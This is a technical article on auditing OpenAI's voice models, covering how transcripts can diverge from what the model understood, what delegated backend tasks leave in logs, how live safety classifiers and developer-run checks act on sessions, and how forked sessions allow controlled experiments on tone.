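According to OpenAI's developer reference, the Realtime API's voice model takes in the user's audio directly, and a separate speech recogniser transcribes it. The two run independently, so the transcript may arrive before or after the reply. OpenAI warns that the transcript may differ from the voice model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide".

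OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example from an insurance call. The recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly replied that the caller had been in an auto accident. The nonsense word makes this mistake easy to spot, but other mistakes produce sensible sentences. Suppose a caller orders fifteen chairs:

| Number in the log | Number the voice model orders | Likely conclusion from the log | What actually happened |
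|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen | Fifty | The model understood the request but ordered the wrong number | The model misrecognised the number |
| Fifty | Fifteen | The order is wrong | The order is right and the log is wrong |
| Fifty | Fifty | The order is right | Both systems misrecognised the number |

An auditor who has only the log and the order would reach the wrong conclusion in all three cases. It helps if the voice model repeats important details, for example "Fifty chairs, is that right?" The reply then gives evidence of how the model interpreted the caller, who can correct any mistake before the order goes through.

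The log also depends on which recogniser the developer chooses. OpenAI plans to shut down the recogniser gpt-4o-transcribe on 26 February 2027. Developers who replace it may get different transcripts even if the voice model stays the same, so an auditor comparing old and new logs needs to know which recogniser produced each one. Microsoft lists compliance reviews among the uses of a newer recogniser, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, and a separate transcript works well for checking what the caller said.

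Developers can instead send the Realtime model a second request, asking it to transcribe the user's latest words without adding the result to the conversation. In OpenAI's demonstration, a caller spells out a name. The separate recogniser writes it as an ordinary name, while the Realtime model's transcript keeps the individual letters. In OpenAI's examples, this method costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation.

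The second transcript is better evidence of how the voice model interpreted the speech because the same model produces it, but it comes from a separate run with different instructions, and the model could interpret an ambiguous sound differently each time. Earlier parts of the conversation can help the model recognise a name the caller has already mentioned, but they can also lead it to choose a likely word over the one the caller said, much as Whisper wrote "white rice" for "white lice".

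The documentation for GPT-Live is less specific. In the September announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 "natively provides ASR transcripts and response text" (ASR is automatic speech recognition). This could mean that the voice network writes the transcript itself, or that OpenAI's service includes a separate recogniser. The warning about a separate model applies to the Realtime API, so it does not show which reading is correct for GPT-Live. OpenAI does warn that GPT-Live's transcripts may contain mistakes.

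It is also unclear how GPT-Live produces the text of its own replies. Moshi writes a text token before the matching audio tokens, but OpenAI does not document whether GPT-Live does anything similar. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* recommends checking the audio itself where exact wording matters, as in a legal disclosure.

GPT-Live's transcripts arrive in fragments, each with an approximate start and end time, and the two speakers' fragments can overlap. If a caller says "yes" while GPT-Live is reading out a list of trains, an auditor can use these times to estimate which train the caller meant. The times do not show exactly when the caller heard each word, because playback can lag behind the model's output.

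### What a delegated task leaves in the log

OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* gives the example of an assistant that books appointments. When a caller asks which times are free on Friday, GPT-Live delegates the request to the backend (the model or program that does the delegated work), which calls a function to check the calendar. GPT-Live then discusses the available times with the caller. The table shows what a developer can log at each step.

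| Step | Text that a developer can log | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The caller speaks | Transcript fragments with times | Tone of voice and the model's own interpretation |
| GPT-Live delegates | A task number, a time and the type of backend | The request itself and the reason for delegating |
| The backend calls a function | The function's name, its inputs and its result | Why the backend chose that function |
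| The backend answers | The answer text | Whether GPT-Live will repeat it accurately |
| GPT-Live replies | The text of its speech, with times | Tone of voice and whether the caller heard the reply |

How much of the request a developer can read depends on who runs the backend. If the developer's application runs it, the application has to assemble the request from the transcripts and its saved records, so it can log every word it sends. If OpenAI runs the backend, its service supplies the conversation context. The status events the developer receives have no field for this context, so they do not show exactly what the backend received. Developers can still log the instructions they wrote for the backend and the functions it called.

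When the application builds the request from a transcript, an error in the transcript can affect the outcome, as it can in a pipeline. If a caller asks for Sunday but the transcript contains "Monday", GPT-Live may interpret the audio correctly and talk about Sunday while the backend looks for times on Monday. OpenAI does not describe this failure, but it could occur because the reply can depend on the audio while the booking depends on the transcript. Logging both the request and GPT-Live's reply would help reveal it.

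Delegation also brings back the problem of losing the acoustic surplus, the information that a transcript leaves out. GPT-Live does not automatically send the caller's audio to the backend. OpenAI gives the example of an answering machine's beep. If the backend needs that information, the application has to send the audio to a separate detector. The sarcasm in "great, another meeting" could also be lost if the backend receives only the words.

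The log makes some errors easy to find. If GPT-Live offers an appointment at three o'clock and no function result contains that time, it probably invented the appointment. If the backend returned "Thursday at 2:00 PM" and GPT-Live's reply contains "Tuesday", the mistake happened after the backend finished. These comparisons matter because OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase results rather than read them out. If GPT-Live answers without delegating, the log contains only the conversation and doesn't show why GPT-Live didn't delegate.

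When a caller interrupts, GPT-Live may stop speaking while the backend completes a booking. The log may therefore contain a correct answer that never reached the caller. An auditor investigating a complaint needs the booking record, the text of the reply and evidence of which audio the caller's device played.

In long calls, the log may also contain information that GPT-Live no longer has. GPT-Live can hold 128,000 tokens of context, including audio tokens that do not appear in the transcript. Once the context is more than 90% full, OpenAI starts a replacement copy of the voice system within the same session. The copy receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, including a summary of older messages if one is available. A nut allergy that the caller mentioned an hour earlier, for example, may still be in the log but missing from the copy's context.

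### Checks that act during a conversation

OpenAI tests its models before release and also runs classifiers on live sessions. *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that classifiers monitor GPT-Realtime-2 sessions and that the service can halt conversations that break its rules on harmful content. The *GPT-Live System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes checks on both the user's input and the model's output. These checks can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text or end the conversation.

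The card gives no precision or recall for these checks and does not explain whether they use transcripts, sound or both. Developers can observe some of the checks' effects. When a safety filter ends a GPT-Live session, the closing record gives "content" as the reason, but that alone does not identify the words or sounds that triggered the filter. In other cases, the service cuts off the current speech and sends an error message, but the session continues.

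OpenAI's newer safety tests use synthetic speech and recordings from users who agreed to share them. The company selected difficult cases, so the scores do not represent ordinary conversations. On the real examples, GPT-Live-1 generally matched or outperformed the older voice mode. Its score for handling emotional reliance was lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI calls this test "voice-native" but describes transcribing the recordings before generating the model's responses, and does not specify whether GPT-Live received the sound or the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test could not show how GPT-Live responds to a distressed or mocking tone.

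Developers can add their own checks by connecting a server to the session, as OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* explains. The server receives the transcripts as they grow and can block a booking or send GPT-Live a correction. A transcription error may cause a check to miss a problem or block a harmless request, and a correction cannot undo speech the caller has already heard.

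To prevent that, a developer can hold back each stretch of audio until its transcript has passed the check, but this adds a delay to a system designed for fast conversation. The blocked speech also stays in GPT-Live's context, so the model may later refer to something the caller never heard.

### Experiments that do not need the weights

An auditor who suspects a transcript is wrong needs the original recording, but OpenAI does not store GPT-Live recordings by default. If a developer turns storage on and the project's data policy allows it, OpenAI keeps a stereo recording for 30 days, with the incoming audio on the left channel and GPT-Live's output on the right. Developers can also receive copies of the audio during the call, but the copy of the incoming audio may include speech from when the microphone was muted, and OpenAI notes that this copy does not show which samples the model processed.

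Stored conversations also make controlled experiments possible. A developer can start several new sessions from the same saved conversation, which OpenAI calls forking, and then give each session different audio. To test whether GPT-Live responds to sarcasm, an auditor could fork a conversation many times and continue half of the copies with a sincere "great, another meeting" and the other half with a sarcastic one. The effect of the tone is

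effect = P(sympathetic reply | sarcastic) − P(sympathetic reply | sincere).

If 40 of 50 replies to the sarcastic version are sympathetic, compared with 15 of 50 to the sincere version, the effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The standard error is about 0.09, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The auditor should also log whether GPT-Live delegated the reply, because a backend that receives only text could not respond to the tone.

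This experiment resembles activation patching, except that the auditor changes the input instead of a hidden representation. It can show that the way a person speaks influences the answer, even when the logged words are identical. More recordings with altered pitch or rhythm could narrow down which property of the voice matters. But without the weights, an auditor cannot tell where the network stores this information, or whether GPT-Live encodes a tone that it never uses.

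The results also apply only to the combination of models the auditor tested. OpenAI plans to keep updating the model GPT-Live delegates to in ChatGPT, so the same spoken question may get a different answer after an update even if the voice model has not changed. Developers using the API choose the backend model themselves and can keep it fixed while they vary the voice.
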